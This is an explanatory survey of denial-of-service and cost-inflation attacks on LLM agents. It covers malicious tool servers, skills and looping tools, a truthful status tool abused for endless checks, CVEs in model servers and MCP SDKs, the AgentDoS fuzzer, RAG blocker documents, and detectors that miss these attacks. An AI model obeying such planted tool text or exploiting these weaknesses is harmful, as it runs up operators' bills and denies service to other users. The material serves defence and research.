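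Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 464 questions from two sets of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL. Under attack, the models averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens per task. The best-known result is a 658-fold increase for Mistral Large on BFCL, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest increase was 66-fold, for ByteDance's Seed-32B on ToolBench. Seed-32B wrote more under attack than Mistral Large did, at 85,037 tokens, but its increase was smaller because it already wrote 1,298 tokens per harmless task.

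Each model call could output at most 16,384 tokens, which limits any attack that relies on a single response. A comparable attack that put a decoy puzzle in the user's question drew at most about 13,000 tokens, whereas six calls at the limit allow about 98,000. The search strengthened the attack but wasn't essential to it, since on Qwen-3-32B a hand-written server text drew 37,425 tokens per ToolBench task, compared with 65,273 for the optimised text. Optimisation mainly made the attack more reliable, raising its success rate from 51% of tasks to 81%.

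An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the long series of calls and still answered correctly. Attacks succeeded in 76 to 96% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, while unattacked agents answered 84 to 100% correctly. Some of the gap between these rates comes from tasks where the agent ignored the attacker's procedure but answered correctly, so the attacks may have caused fewer wrong answers than the gap suggests.

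The attack also affected other users. Peak KV cache use rose from under 1% of available memory to between 35% and 74%, and a harmless workload on the same machine ran at about half its usual speed. However, the tests ran in an emulator with prepared tool results, and each task needed only one tool.

#### The same idea in a working agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. It learns new tasks from "skills", which are folders of written instructions and sometimes code, many of them from strangers. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a skill that required the agent to pass several rounds of fake verification, each with a long list of numbers, before it could fetch what the user wanted. They installed the skill in a complete OpenClaw system connected to three commercial models.

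The strongest version required five rounds with 2,000 numbers each. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's input from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens, a factor of 16.4, but the model wrote only 1,273 tokens in the whole session. Gemini started to write out the list, then switched to a short script that could produce it. DeepSeek V4 Flash used a script early on, and its input rose by a factor of only 2.7 to 2.9, regardless of the list's length. An agent with a command line can produce a long list with few output tokens because it doesn't have to write every digit itself. Most of the remaining token use came from rereading the instructions and history at every step.

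In another version, one number in the list changed each round to keep the agent from reusing an old list. In the recorded sessions, this version used more input than the fixed list, but DeepSeek read the new number from the tool's reply and adjusted its script.

The list-price cost of a request rose from 2 to 29 cents with Gemini, from 0.8 to 2.3 cents with DeepSeek and from 19 cents to $1.01 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Dong, Guo and colleagues describe these as upper bounds because the figures ignore cache discounts, which could be large. With Claude, total input rose about fivefold, but uncached input rose only from 9,113 to 14,995 tokens. With Gemini, both total and uncached input rose about 16-fold.

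In Claude's most expensive session, the history outgrew the context window, OpenClaw compacted it, and the agent never returned the result. A study that counted only attacks with correct final answers would have excluded this session.

### Tools that send the agent in circles

In both of these attacks, the tool eventually gives the agent what it needs. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead left the useful tools alone and added 14 others to the agent's list. Some required repeated confirmations. Others led the agent through analysis, checking and refinement, then sent it back to the start. The rest proposed side tasks, such as a review of historical background. No single step looked absurd, since careful engineers do check and refine their work.

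Lee and colleagues first tested a simple agent that had 100 ordinary tools besides the 14 malicious ones. Its total token use rose by a factor of up to 14.6. They then tested Qwen-Code, a real coding agent, on seven programming problems that every model had solved without extra tools. Token use rose by factors ranging from 5.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 142.4 for MiniMax-M2, whose average went from 45,900 to 6.5 million tokens. In the worst case, GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens on one problem, 971 times the normal amount.

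Most of these tokens must have been old text that the model reread, because GLM-4.6 used an average of 33.8 million tokens in 925 seconds, or about 37,000 a second, far faster than such a model can write. That is why its running time rose only 10-fold while its token use rose 101-fold.

The factors were also high partly because the limits were generous. Lee and colleagues allowed 1,000 turns per session and up to 20 tool calls in a row within a turn, and they had to stop several runs by force. A host with a limit of 50 turns would have ended those sessions much earlier. The researchers tested only open-weight models because they did not want to risk breaking commercial providers' terms.

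Shortening the model's reasoning did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues blocked words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce another round of reasoning, but one model still used 15 times as many tokens on a mathematics test. The method shortens individual steps but doesn't stop the malicious tools from adding more of them.

Ordinary tools can make the problem worse. On a science test, GLM-4.7 used 6.1 times the normal number of tokens when it had only the 14 malicious tools, and 10.8 times when it also had the 100 ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that ordinary calls between the malicious ones make the repetition harder to recognise, but they did not test this explanation separately.

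### A truthful status tool

An attack can work even if the tool contains no padding, false results or instruction to call again. In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a customer of a company that sells business software with a built-in agent. The customer pays a fixed subscription, and the company pays for the model. The customer submits a tool that reports whether a background process, such as the synchronisation of a staff directory, has finished. They give the agent a normal task and ask it not to stop until it has confirmed that the synchronisation is complete.

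If colleagues keep changing the directory, the process may never finish, because the tool correctly reports that updates are pending and the agent checks again. Yu et al. separated the effects of the tool, the request and the updates by changing one at a time. They gave an agent running Qwen3.8-27B up to 40 model turns to create a chat channel and post a message.

| Situation | All tool calls | Status checks |
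|---|---|---|
| Status tool available, original request | 4 | 0 |
| Request to confirm, but no status tool | 7 | 0 |
| Both, with no new updates | 5 | 1 |
| Both, with ten updates and then none | 37 | 33 |
| Both, with continuous updates | 40 | 36 |
| Continuous updates, but the tool tracks only those present at the first check | 22 | 18 |

A company that tests the tool on a quiet system will see it finish promptly, because the agent's behaviour changes only when the tool, the request and a busy system are combined. The last row suggests the problem could be fixed by having the tool report on a fixed set of updates, excluding later arrivals. The agent can then finish, although it still wastes calls while it waits. An ordinary program might wait a minute between checks, but this agent made a new model call for each check.

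With a limit of 200 steps instead of 40, the same kind of task took 200 calls. The step limit therefore determines the factor, much as output caps did for single answers. The highest factor in the study was 94, for Claude Sonnet 5 in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, where requests rose from 29 to about 2,700. On another benchmark, Toolathlon, the factor was below 2 for all four models. Every attacked run completed its original task.

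Caching would probably remove much of the direct expense. In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues found that attacked sessions used 8.7 times as many tokens as normal ones when they counted text every time the agent reread it, but an estimated 1.6 times as many when they counted repeated text only once. The lower figure estimates the amount of distinct text rather than the amount billed, and it doesn't measure the load on the business software that has to answer each status check.

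The study is less realistic because the researchers simulated the background process. In the main control experiment, a new update arrived every three seconds while the system needed four to process one, so the queue could never empty. Many real directories would go hours without an update, so an attacker would need to find a process that is always behind or create the updates themselves.

### Why the factors cannot be ranked

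The largest published factors from these studies differ nearly 900-fold, but they measure different things.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the factor counts | Baseline | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Results of an approved tool | Input tokens in a session | First model call of the same session | 14,293 |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server's text | Output tokens per task | Same tasks, unmodified server | 658 |
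| Lee and colleagues | 14 extra tools | Input and output tokens, averaged over problems | Same problems without the extra tools | 142 |
| Yu and colleagues | A status tool and a request | Tool calls or software requests | Same task without the attack | 94 |
| Dong, Guo and colleagues | An installed skill | Input tokens per request | Comparable ordinary request | 16 |

The earlier example shows how much the baseline matters. A harmless session with a 2,000-token prompt, 5,000-token results and 20 calls uses 990,000 input tokens, which is 495 times its first call, so the measure in *Persistent Billable State* would give it a factor of 495. With a 20,000-token prompt, the same work would use more tokens in total, 1.35 million, but the factor would fall to 68.

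Clawdrain looks weak partly because the harmless requests used for comparison were already large. A real OpenClaw request starts with long instructions and descriptions of every installed skill, so even harmless requests used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. Harmless tasks in the Beyond Max Tokens emulator produced as few as 87 output tokens. OpenClaw also let the models write scripts, which removed most of the kind of output that the emulator measured.

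Ranking the attacks by absolute token use gives a different order. The average attacked session with GLM-4.6 in Qwen-Code used 33.8 million tokens, more than a hundred times as many as Clawdrain's worst session. That comparison isn't fair either, because the coding agent could run for 1,000 turns. A fair ranking would need the same agent, tasks, limits and prices, with cached and uncached input counted separately. None of the five studies tests all the attacks that way. Yu and colleagues came closest by running versions of three other attacks, none from the studies in the table, on the same two tasks with a limit of 40 turns. On one task with Qwen, OverServe and an attack called LoopTrap both raised tool calls exactly tenfold, because both reached the limit.

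Clawdrain probably provides the most useful evidence for owners because it tested a complete agent with commercial models. Its results suggest that this type of attack can make a single request several times more expensive, and sometimes 15 times. The studies that report larger increases show what can happen when the host doesn't tightly limit steps or output.

### What a correct answer hides

Companies usually judge an agent by whether it completes its task, but that check can miss these attacks. On a set of difficult science questions, most models in Lee and colleagues' test kept between 90 and 102% of their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens.

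Automated monitors did little better when they read the whole record of a task. Zhou and colleagues used two safety models to judge each record, and separately told the agent to monitor itself for suspicious behaviour. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked tasks. The safety models check for dangerous content, which a long list of numbers doesn't contain. Perplexity filters also failed, because the attack text was easier to predict than some ordinary tool descriptions. A threshold strict enough to catch it would also have blocked legitimate tools.

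Scanners that inspect a tool before installation have even less evidence of an attack with OverServe, because the tool does what its description promises. Five scanners flagged none of 22 such tools. Of two research detectors, one flagged three and the other flagged one.

Someone who checks time or cost can still detect the attack when the agent's answer is correct. MiniMax-M2 took 38 minutes on average for programming problems that it normally solved in under 90 seconds. In Clawdrain, one Gemini session took 56 seconds longer than normal and made nine more model calls. Whether anyone would notice depends on the interface. A chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal may show only "Thinking…", which the malicious skill told the agent to display. A scheduled overnight task may show nothing until the bill arrives.

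Not all attacked agents answer correctly. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, three models fell below 10% accuracy on a basic programming test, and three lost 33 to 37 percentage points on a mathematics exam. Some agents ran out of steps, and others abandoned a correct solution during the forced revisions. Tasks with many intermediate checks gave the malicious tools more chances to interrupt. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would therefore do better to target simple look-ups than long programming jobs.

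### Loops without an attacker

Agents also get stuck when nobody is attacking them. Lee and colleagues had to exclude some hard programming problems because models sometimes looped on them for a long time even without malicious tools. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with access to email, chat and files that fell into long conversations with each other, and that started endless background processes after harmless requests.

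Some of these loops are visible in the source code. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that looks for cycles in which an agent can repeat a costly step without an effective limit. It reported 74 suspected cases in 6,549 public agent projects. The researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The most common causes were unlimited retries (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14).

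One confirmed case is in a virtual assistant that Nvidia published as a template for other developers. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a message to the history asking for a real answer and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, and each one makes the history longer. In another project, LiteRAG, a planner keeps calling the model until it returns a plan in the right format. The program discards the error message each time, so the model isn't told what was wrong.

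Popular frameworks offer limits on the number of turns, but developers may switch them off or put them in the wrong place. For example, if an agent is limited to ten turns per attempt but an outer program repeats the attempt until an evaluator accepts the result, the total number of turns is unlimited.

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those searched, but Hou and colleagues examined code and did not measure how often the loops occur in use. An unlimited retry may do no harm for years if the model nearly always returns a valid answer. Their program also leaves out loops that depend on the agent's goal, such as a search that the code permits but no sensible person would continue. The endless status checks in OverServe are close to this type.

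Accidental and malicious loops use the same mechanisms, so an attacker may only need to trigger an existing fault. For example, a document that reliably causes the planner's format check to fail could keep an unlimited retry loop running. Hou and colleagues include such inputs in their threat model, but they did not test attacks on the projects they found.

The main practical difference between an attack and an accidental loop is that an attacker can adapt. An accidental loop often repeats the same error, and the agent may never produce an answer, so stopping the agent after several identical failures could catch many cases. A malicious tool can vary its results, report progress and finally deliver the right answer. Zhou and colleagues found that the attack usually still worked when they limited tokens or tool calls per session, and that it used as much of the allowance as it could. The limits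 reduced the damage but didn't reveal that anything was wrong. In OverServe, even a person reading the log might be unable to tell an attack from an accident, because an honest administrator could have installed the same tool and made the same request.

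## Bugs in agent frameworks and model servers that one request can trigger

The unlimited retry loops that Hou and colleagues found are coding mistakes, and a developer can usually remove one by adding a counter. Software defects like these make a program do work or hold memory that no user needs, so fixing them has little or no effect on legitimate users. A patch can't remove the load from a hard question that needs a long answer, because the model is doing what its owner pays for, and a strict output cap also cuts off honest users.

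Padded tool results are expensive but valid, so there is no bug to fix. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues note that MCP advises clients to check structured results against a declared format, but a result can pass that check and still cost a great deal.

Developers announce bugs in advisories, and most of these bugs get a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Many also get a severity score from 0 to 10, where 4.0 to 6.9 is medium and 7.0 to 8.9 is high. Two versions of the scoring system are in use, and they can give the same bug different scores.

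### Missing size checks

The model server vLLM lets a client request several alternative answers to one prompt. Versions before 0.19.0 did not limit the number, according to *CVE-2026-34756* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The server copied the request once for each answer, so a single request could create millions of copies. Making them blocked the event loop, which handles all clients in turn, so other clients got no reply. The server then ran out of memory and crashed.

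Unlike an attack that fills the KV cache with long but valid answers, this crash happened in ordinary memory before the request reached the scheduling queue, so a better scheduler would not have prevented it. A limit on requests per minute would not have prevented it either, because one request was enough.

*CVE-2026-34756* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the bug a medium severity score of 6.5. That score is for an attacker who has an account, although the entry's title includes the word "unauthenticated". If the attacker needs no account, the same formula gives 7.5, which is high. Operators should therefore check whether their server requires a key when deciding how urgently to patch.

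Even after the patch, vLLM lacked a limit on another field, which lets a client put several prompts into one request. The number of prompts had no upper limit from version 0.19.0 until 0.26.0, according to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution. The server created a separate job for each prompt. Developers have to set a limit for every field that can multiply work, and a missing limit may go unnoticed until someone abuses it.

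A program can also check the wrong size. vLLM limited the compressed size of uploaded audio but not the much larger decoded size, according to Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of a vLLM advisory. Similarly, OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, could decode images and other media before checking their decoded size, according to GitLab's advisory database. GitLab's *GHSA-h89v-j3x9-8wqj* (2026) describes another OpenClaw fault, in which archives could expand during installation without a strict limit on processor time, memory or disk space.

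### Recursion and slow pattern matching

LlamaIndex is a framework that loads documents so that language models can search them. Its reader for JSON, a data format in which lists can contain other lists, calls itself for each level of nesting. Python limits the depth of such calls, so a deeply nested file can trigger an error, and a program that does not handle the error may crash. *CVE-2025-5302* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the bug 8.6 (high) and lists version 0.12.38 as the fix.

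GitLab's *CVE-2025-5472* (2025) described the same weakness a month earlier, in version 0.12.28, and attributed it to a missing depth check. INCIBE's entry is for version 0.12.37, so the reader was still vulnerable nine releases later. As with decoy puzzles, an attacker may only need to plant a file for the agent to load.

Matching text against a regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern, can take far longer than the length of the text suggests. This can happen when one repetition sits inside another, as in "one or more groups, each of one or more letters". There are 2^(n−1) ways to split n letters into such groups. If the text does not match, many matching programs try nearly all of them before giving up. At 100 million tries a second, 30 letters would take about 5 seconds and 40 letters about an hour and a half.

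MCP's TypeScript SDK generated expressions of this kind when it compared resource addresses with templates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026) explains that a malicious address could make the whole process unresponsive. Node.js, which runs these servers, normally executes code on one thread, so one stuck comparison blocks every client. The bug scores 7.5 under the older version of the scoring system and 8.7 under the newer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0621* lists version 1.25.2 as the fixed release.

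### Errors that stop the whole server

A bad request should fail without affecting anyone else. In the MCP Python SDK before version 1.10.0, a client with an open session could crash the server by triggering an uncaught error. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53365* (2025) rates this 8.7 (high) and notes that the effect depends on the deployment. A supervisor program shortens the outage by restarting the server, but the attacker can send the request again.

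A model server takes longer to restart because it has to reload the model's weights, and users lose every answer in progress. VulDB's *vLLM up to 0.11.x allocation of resources* (2026) describes a crash in servers running models built on Idefics3, a design that reads images as well as text. Certain images produced data in a shape the code did not expect, and the error stopped the entire server, including for users who had sent only text. vLLM's developers fixed the bug in version 0.12.0.

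### Sessions that never end

Some defects do little harm at first because each request leaves only a small amount of memory behind. Until the protocol changed in July 2026, an MCP client opened a session with a handshake and then sent its session ID with later requests. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* includes a 2026 advisory reporting that affected versions of the Python SDK never freed the memory for these sessions. Sessions did not expire, and the server did not limit their number. A session's entry stayed in the server's list even after the client ended it. If the server refused a session's first request, the session also stayed in the list, along with a running task.

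Other MCP software had nearly the same bug. OSV's *CVE-2026-67430* gives the bug in the Ruby kit a score of 5.3, or medium, and lists version 0.23.0 as the fix. Spring's *Unbounded persistent session allocation via repeated initialize requests* (2026) rates the one in Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, as high and lists version 2.0.1 as the fix. The Ruby score is based on only a limited loss of service, whereas Spring warns of a denial of service for all legitimate clients, so severity labels are a poor guide to which of these leaks to fix first.

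According to Model Context Protocol documentation, the current Python kit sets three limits by default. A session expires after 30 idle minutes, the server rejects messages larger than 4 MiB before parsing them, and it holds at most 10,000 sessions. When full, it rejects new clients but keeps serving existing ones. The session limit prevents a crash, but an attacker could still shut out new users by opening about six idle sessions a second. Since each lasts 30 minutes, that rate could keep all 10,000 places occupied.

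Real Python (2026) reports that the MCP version of 28 July 2026 dropped sessions from the protocol. A server that supports only the new version has no protocol sessions to leak. But Zhang and colleagues point out that tools can still pass clients a reference to stored data and get that reference back later. A developer who stores data this way must decide when to delete it, and could recreate the same leak.

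### How AgentDoS searches for resource bugs

People found the bugs above one at a time. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes AgentDoS, a program that searches an agent's code for ways to exhaust its memory or disk. AgentDoS is a directed grey-box fuzzer. A fuzzer runs software on many generated inputs and watches for failures. This one is "directed" because it aims at particular lines of code, and "grey-box" because it uses some information from inside the running program, such as which functions ran.

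An ordinary fuzzer changes inputs more or less at random, for example by flipping bits. This rarely produces a sentence that makes an agent choose its download tool and fetch something very large. AgentDoS therefore examines the code first and has a language model write the prompts.

AgentDoS first lists every operation that adds to a list, parses a web page, fetches data or writes a file. It then works out when the agent releases the memory or disk space each one uses. For a file, it looks for code that later deletes the same path, either after the current turn or when the chat session ends. For memory, it checks whether the data is local to one function or held in a variable that outlives the function. It discards operations that users cannot influence or that already have a size limit.

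For each remaining operation, the language model receives the names of the functions that lead to it and the agent's standing instructions, and writes a first prompt. AgentDoS runs the prompt and calculates a priority:

priority = 0.5 × (1/d + r) + 0.5 × u − n

Here d is the distance in the code between the point the agent reached and the target operation, and r is the language model's rating, out of 15 points, of how well the prompt fits the target. The variable u is the percentage of total memory or disk used, and n is the number of times AgentDoS has already chosen this prompt. Subtracting n keeps the search from choosing the same prompt forever. A prompt that only reaches the right function earns about 8 points at most, while one that fills 40% of the disk earns 20 from disk use alone.

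The language model then rewrites the highest-priority prompt. Until the agent reaches the target, the rewrite is meant to make it choose the right tool. After that, the rewrite is meant to increase consumption, sometimes by pointing the agent to very large or deeply nested files on the researchers' server.

How AgentDoS sends its prompts also depends on when the agent frees the resource. If the agent frees it after each turn, a single prompt has to exhaust it. If the agent frees it when the session ends, AgentDoS sends repeated prompts in the same session. If the agent never frees it, usage can build up over many sessions. AgentDoS reports a vulnerability when the agent stops responding while carrying out the target operation.

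### 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents

Luo and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services, with GPT-4.1 as the model. They found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of them.

| When the agent releases the resource | Operations examined | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| After one turn | 1,566 | 17 |
| When the chat session ends | 286 | 5 |
| Never | 173 | 14 |

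About 9% of the operations examined used memory or disk space that the agent never releases, but these operations led to 39% of the vulnerabilities. All 14 of those vulnerabilities involved files on disk. In the five best-known agents, 38% of these operations belonged to tools such as downloaders, and most of the others wrote logs for developers.

One agent with more than 35,000 GitHub stars kept each session's history in memory, and nothing limited how large it could grow. In other agents, a growing history eventually exceeds the model's context window, which ends the session and accidentally limits memory use. This agent by default sent none of the history to the model, so that limit didn't apply.

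None of the 36 reports was a false positive, partly because AgentDoS reports a flaw only after the agent has stopped responding. But the test machines were small. Each agent got the minimum hardware its developers required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk if they gave no figure, and some of the test files were about 30 GB. Slow leaks would take longer to cause a failure on a larger server.

The reported detection rate of 94.7%, or 36 of 38 known flaws, is less convincing. Luo and colleagues found the two flaws that AgentDoS missed by checking a random sample of 103 operations it had not flagged, about 5% of all unflagged operations. If the rest contain flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 39 in total and found slightly under half. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two cases, but 94.7% is probably too high.

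Luo and colleagues compared AgentDoS only with AgentFuzz, an earlier fuzzer for agents that looks for other kinds of bug, such as ways to run an attacker's code. AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities of those kinds in 20 agents, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025). When given the same target operations and test for failure as AgentDoS, it found 3 of the 38 vulnerabilities. It missed 5 because it starts a new chat for every prompt, and 30 because it does not try to increase resource consumption after reaching its target. The comparison supports the design of AgentDoS, but AgentFuzz is a weak baseline because it was built for another purpose. In a separate test, AgentDoS found only 16 vulnerabilities when it could not rewrite its first prompts.

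AgentDoS took an average of six hours and about $44 of model use per agent, so a small project could afford to run it before a release. But it requires the source code, and it would not be suited to finding the pattern-matching bug in MCP's TypeScript SDK because it does not check for slow computation.

The researchers reported all 36 vulnerabilities to the developers. Fifteen had received CVE numbers by publication: seven in AutoGPT, five in AgentScope and three in SuperAGI. Some still had no complete fix when the researchers submitted the paper.

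Developers may also blame the wrong person for a failure. An attacker can nearly fill a disk and leave, so that an honest user's next download triggers the crash. That download would look like the cause because it is the last request in the log.

### Repairs, and why a timeout is not enough

The simplest fix is an input limit, which works best when applied before the step that uses the most resources. OSV's *GHSA-p536-vvpp-9mc8* describes a bug, since fixed by OpenClaw's developers, in which a huge or deeply nested web page could exhaust the program's memory. OpenClaw now limits the size of a downloaded page before parsing it, and also checks for abnormal structure. A size limit alone would not be enough, because a fairly small file can contain many levels of nesting.

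Timeouts are useful for work of unpredictable length, but they do not control what the work leaves behind. One agent in Luo and colleagues' study had a 30-second timeout on downloads and a limit on turns per session, but it never deleted the files, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions and downloading more. The researchers estimate that the timeout limited each file to about 300 MB. At that size, 34 downloads would fill a 10 GB disk. The files could have been larger, because the timeout in the Python library shown in their simplified code limits the wait for new data, not the length of the whole download.

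A timeout can also leave work running. Suppose a coding agent starts a test suite, which starts several other programs, and the host stops waiting after 30 seconds. Unless the host also stops the test suite and everything it started, they keep using memory and processor time. The agent sees a failure and may try again, which makes the overload worse. If each abandoned run lasts ten minutes and the agent retries every 30 seconds, about 20 runs will be active at once.

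When a slow pattern match or a flood of copied requests blocks the event loop, a timeout that relies on the same loop cannot take effect. Moving the work to another thread keeps the rest of the program responsive, but Python has no safe way to force a thread to stop. Risky parsing is therefore best done in a separate process, which the operating system can end. Ending the process frees its memory, and an error inside it does not bring down the main server. Starting extra processes and copying data to them takes time, so developers may reserve separate processes for files and patterns from untrusted sources. Containers can also limit memory and processor time.

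The program must also kill only the processes it means to stop, and give them time to shut down cleanly. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27486*, OpenClaw once chose processes to kill by searching for matching command lines across the whole machine, so on a shared computer it could kill another user's processes. Its developers fixed this in version 2026.2.14, but OSV's *CVE-2026-35667* describes another command that still killed processes without first asking them to shut down. Those processes could not clean up, so they could leave behind damaged data and unreleased resources. The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.24. A safer procedure is to request a shutdown, wait briefly, and then kill whatever is still running, including any child processes.

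Cleanup has to happen whether a task succeeds, fails, times out or is refused at the start. Programming languages have constructs that run cleanup code in all of these cases, but not after a forced kill or a power cut, so a server also needs to check for leftover files when it starts. Deletion also works only if the program controls where files can go. SuperAGI deleted the files in its working directory after each chat, but Luo and colleagues found that a specially written filename could place a download outside that directory, where the cleanup didn't delete it.

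After Luo and colleagues reported that downloads could fill AutoGPT's disk, its developers limited each download to 100 MB and each task's directory to 1 GB. They also made the program delete the directory when the task finishes. Automatic deletion does not inconvenience most users, but the size limits could interrupt a long literature review that needs hundreds of papers.

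## Overloading the databases, search indexes and websites that agents use

Download limits protect the disk of the machine that runs an agent, but the agent also depends on search indexes, databases and websites, many of which other people run and use. An attacker can stop the agent by overloading one of these, and agents can overload them even when there is no attacker.

### Where a document search can slow down

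Many agents look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, describe the usual steps. An embedding model turns each stored document into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the model turns it into a vector too. The database then finds

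the k documents d with the highest sim(E(question), E(d))

Here E is the embedding model, sim measures the similarity between two vectors, and k is often about five. The host fetches the text of those documents and adds it to the prompt, and the language model answers.

The search step takes more computation as the collection grows. One collection that Shafran and colleagues used has over 8.8 million web documents. At 768 numbers per vector, a common size, comparing a question with every document takes about 6.8 billion multiplications, and the vectors fill 27 GB at 4 bytes per number. Vector databases therefore build an index that directs the search towards similar vectors, so the search examines only a small part of the collection.

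A filter can cancel most of that saving. Suppose an agent wants five passages from contracts signed in a particular week, and one document in 100,000 qualifies. If the database looks for similar documents first and checks dates afterwards, it may have to go through about 500,000 documents to find five. Filtering by date first is much faster, but only if the database has an index of dates. An attacker who can influence the agent's filters would filter on a field that has no index.

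Adding a document takes more work than storing its text, because the system has to compute a vector and insert it into the index. Anyone who can upload files, or post on a site that the system regularly reads, could submit thousands of long documents and keep both the embedding model and the index busy. Repeated edits have the same effect, since each changed document needs a new vector. The largest job is a full rebuild. The owner needs one after switching embedding models, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. Outsiders can rarely trigger a full rebuild, but many insertions and deletions cause some databases to reorganise parts of the index automatically.

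Each search also holds a database connection while it runs. By Little's law, 100 connections can handle 2,000 searches a second if each takes 50 milliseconds, but only about three a second if each takes 30 seconds. An attacker who has found a slow filter therefore needs very few requests to occupy every connection. The model then has to read the retrieved text, and a decoy puzzle in it, like OverThink's, can lengthen the model's reasoning.

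Published advisories for Milvus, an open-source vector database, describe attacks that don't require heavy traffic. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69111* (2026), anyone who could reach the database's management port could shut down its components, including those that answer searches, without logging in. INCIBE rates the flaw's severity as high (8.7). Six months earlier, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) reported that the same port gave access to all of Milvus's ordinary functions without a login, so an intruder could have inserted or deleted documents in bulk. Blocking outside access to the port, unlike limiting searches, would have prevented both problems without affecting ordinary users, who have no reason to connect to it.

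### One planted document that blocks an answer

An attacker can also deny service without slowing a search system down. Shafran and colleagues made a system decline to answer a particular question by planting a single document, which they call a blocker document. A business owner might plant one among customer reviews to keep an AI system from summarising the negative reviews.

The attacker in this study can edit their own document, ask questions and read the answers, but cannot see the other documents or the models. They must know the exact wording of the victim's question. The blocker starts with that question, which makes the database rank the blocker highly, followed by 50 tokens found by trial and error. In each round, a program picks one position, tries 32 random tokens there, and keeps whichever version brings the system's answer closest to a chosen refusal, such as a statement that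 the documents don't contain enough information.

The database retrieved the blocker for over 97% of the target questions and for no other question in the test. Across six small open models, the blockers stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had previously answered. A plain instruction to ignore the other documents sometimes did better, reaching 90%, but it works only if the model obeys instructions in retrieved text.

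Blockers made for one model rarely worked on another. Shafran and colleagues also optimised some directly against GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and blocked one, three and three out of ten questions respectively. The models date from 2024, and ten questions are too few to estimate a success rate, so the study gives little idea of how well the attack would work on current models.

This attack denies service without raising load. The database still returns five documents, the prompt is about as long as before, and a refusal may be shorter than a proper answer. An operator who monitors response times, memory and spending would see nothing unusual, and spending caps and usage limits would not help. The user may not notice an attack, since language models often decline to answer for innocent reasons.

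Preparing a blocker is much more conspicuous. The program needed an average of 160 rounds with 32 new versions in each, so the attacker edits the document and asks the same question about 5,000 times each. Limiting how often an account can edit a document would slow this attack greatly, but it would not stop someone who plants a plain instruction, which takes only one edit.

Perplexity filters, which failed against attacks written in ordinary sentences, work well on optimised blockers, which had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for normal documents. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the share of blocked questions to between 2% and 16%. However, depending on the model, 5% to 14% of rewordings lost an answer that the original question had received, while 6% to 10% gained one. Retrieving ten documents instead of five reduced the attack's success rate from 66%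 to 51% on one model and from 39% to 26% on another, but it roughly doubles the retrieved text that the operator pays to process.

Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text can also help. In a test with 20 questions, optimised blockers succeeded on 5 to 20% of them with a training method called SecAlign, compared with 25 to 60% without it. Shafran and colleagues warn that such a model may also ignore legitimate instructions.

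### Replayed traffic that slows a monitoring agent

Some agents process data that arrives whether or not anyone sends them a request. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) of Texas Tech University describe an agent they built to watch network traffic, interpret anomalies with a language model, and report on a dashboard. They replayed a recorded denial-of-service attack five times at 10,000 packets a second. The dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, but the longest gap during the test was just over 13 seconds.

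The delay therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7. Elsewhere the paper gives the increase as about 13 times, which is almost certainly a mistake, since the log entries it reproduces are about 12 seconds apart. The prototype ran on a single machine, and the paper doesn't separate the time spent reading packets from the time spent running the model. The experiment shows that heavy traffic can delay such an agent, but it gives little guidance on which part to strengthen or how a larger system would behave.

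In a second test, Zambare and colleagues added 20 false reports of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The part of the agent that sets how long to record traffic then chose longer recordings, which produced very large files and slowed the analysis. A maximum recording length would prevent this, but it could cut off the record of a real attack. A limit on incoming packets would not help, because the extra work came from the agent's own stored data.

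### The many exploratory queries agents send

Agents also put load on the databases they use, even during legitimate work. An analyst who knows a company's database may answer a question with one query, but an agent often has to find out what the tables contain first. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues at Berkeley call this trial-and-error process agentic speculation in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025).

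Researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks, twice each, that required data from two separate databases. The model sent an average of 12.67 queries per run and used only 1.26 of them to try to answer the whole question. It used most of the others to look at tables and columns or to try out part of an answer. About half the runs produced a correct result. When the researchers added hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell by 18% to 10.38 queries.

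Thirteen queries won't overload a database, but operators may run many agents at once or have several attempt the same task. Liu and colleagues found that allowing more attempts raised success rates by 14 to 70% on a benchmark of database questions. Companies that want accurate answers therefore have an incentive to allow more attempts, which increases the load on the database.

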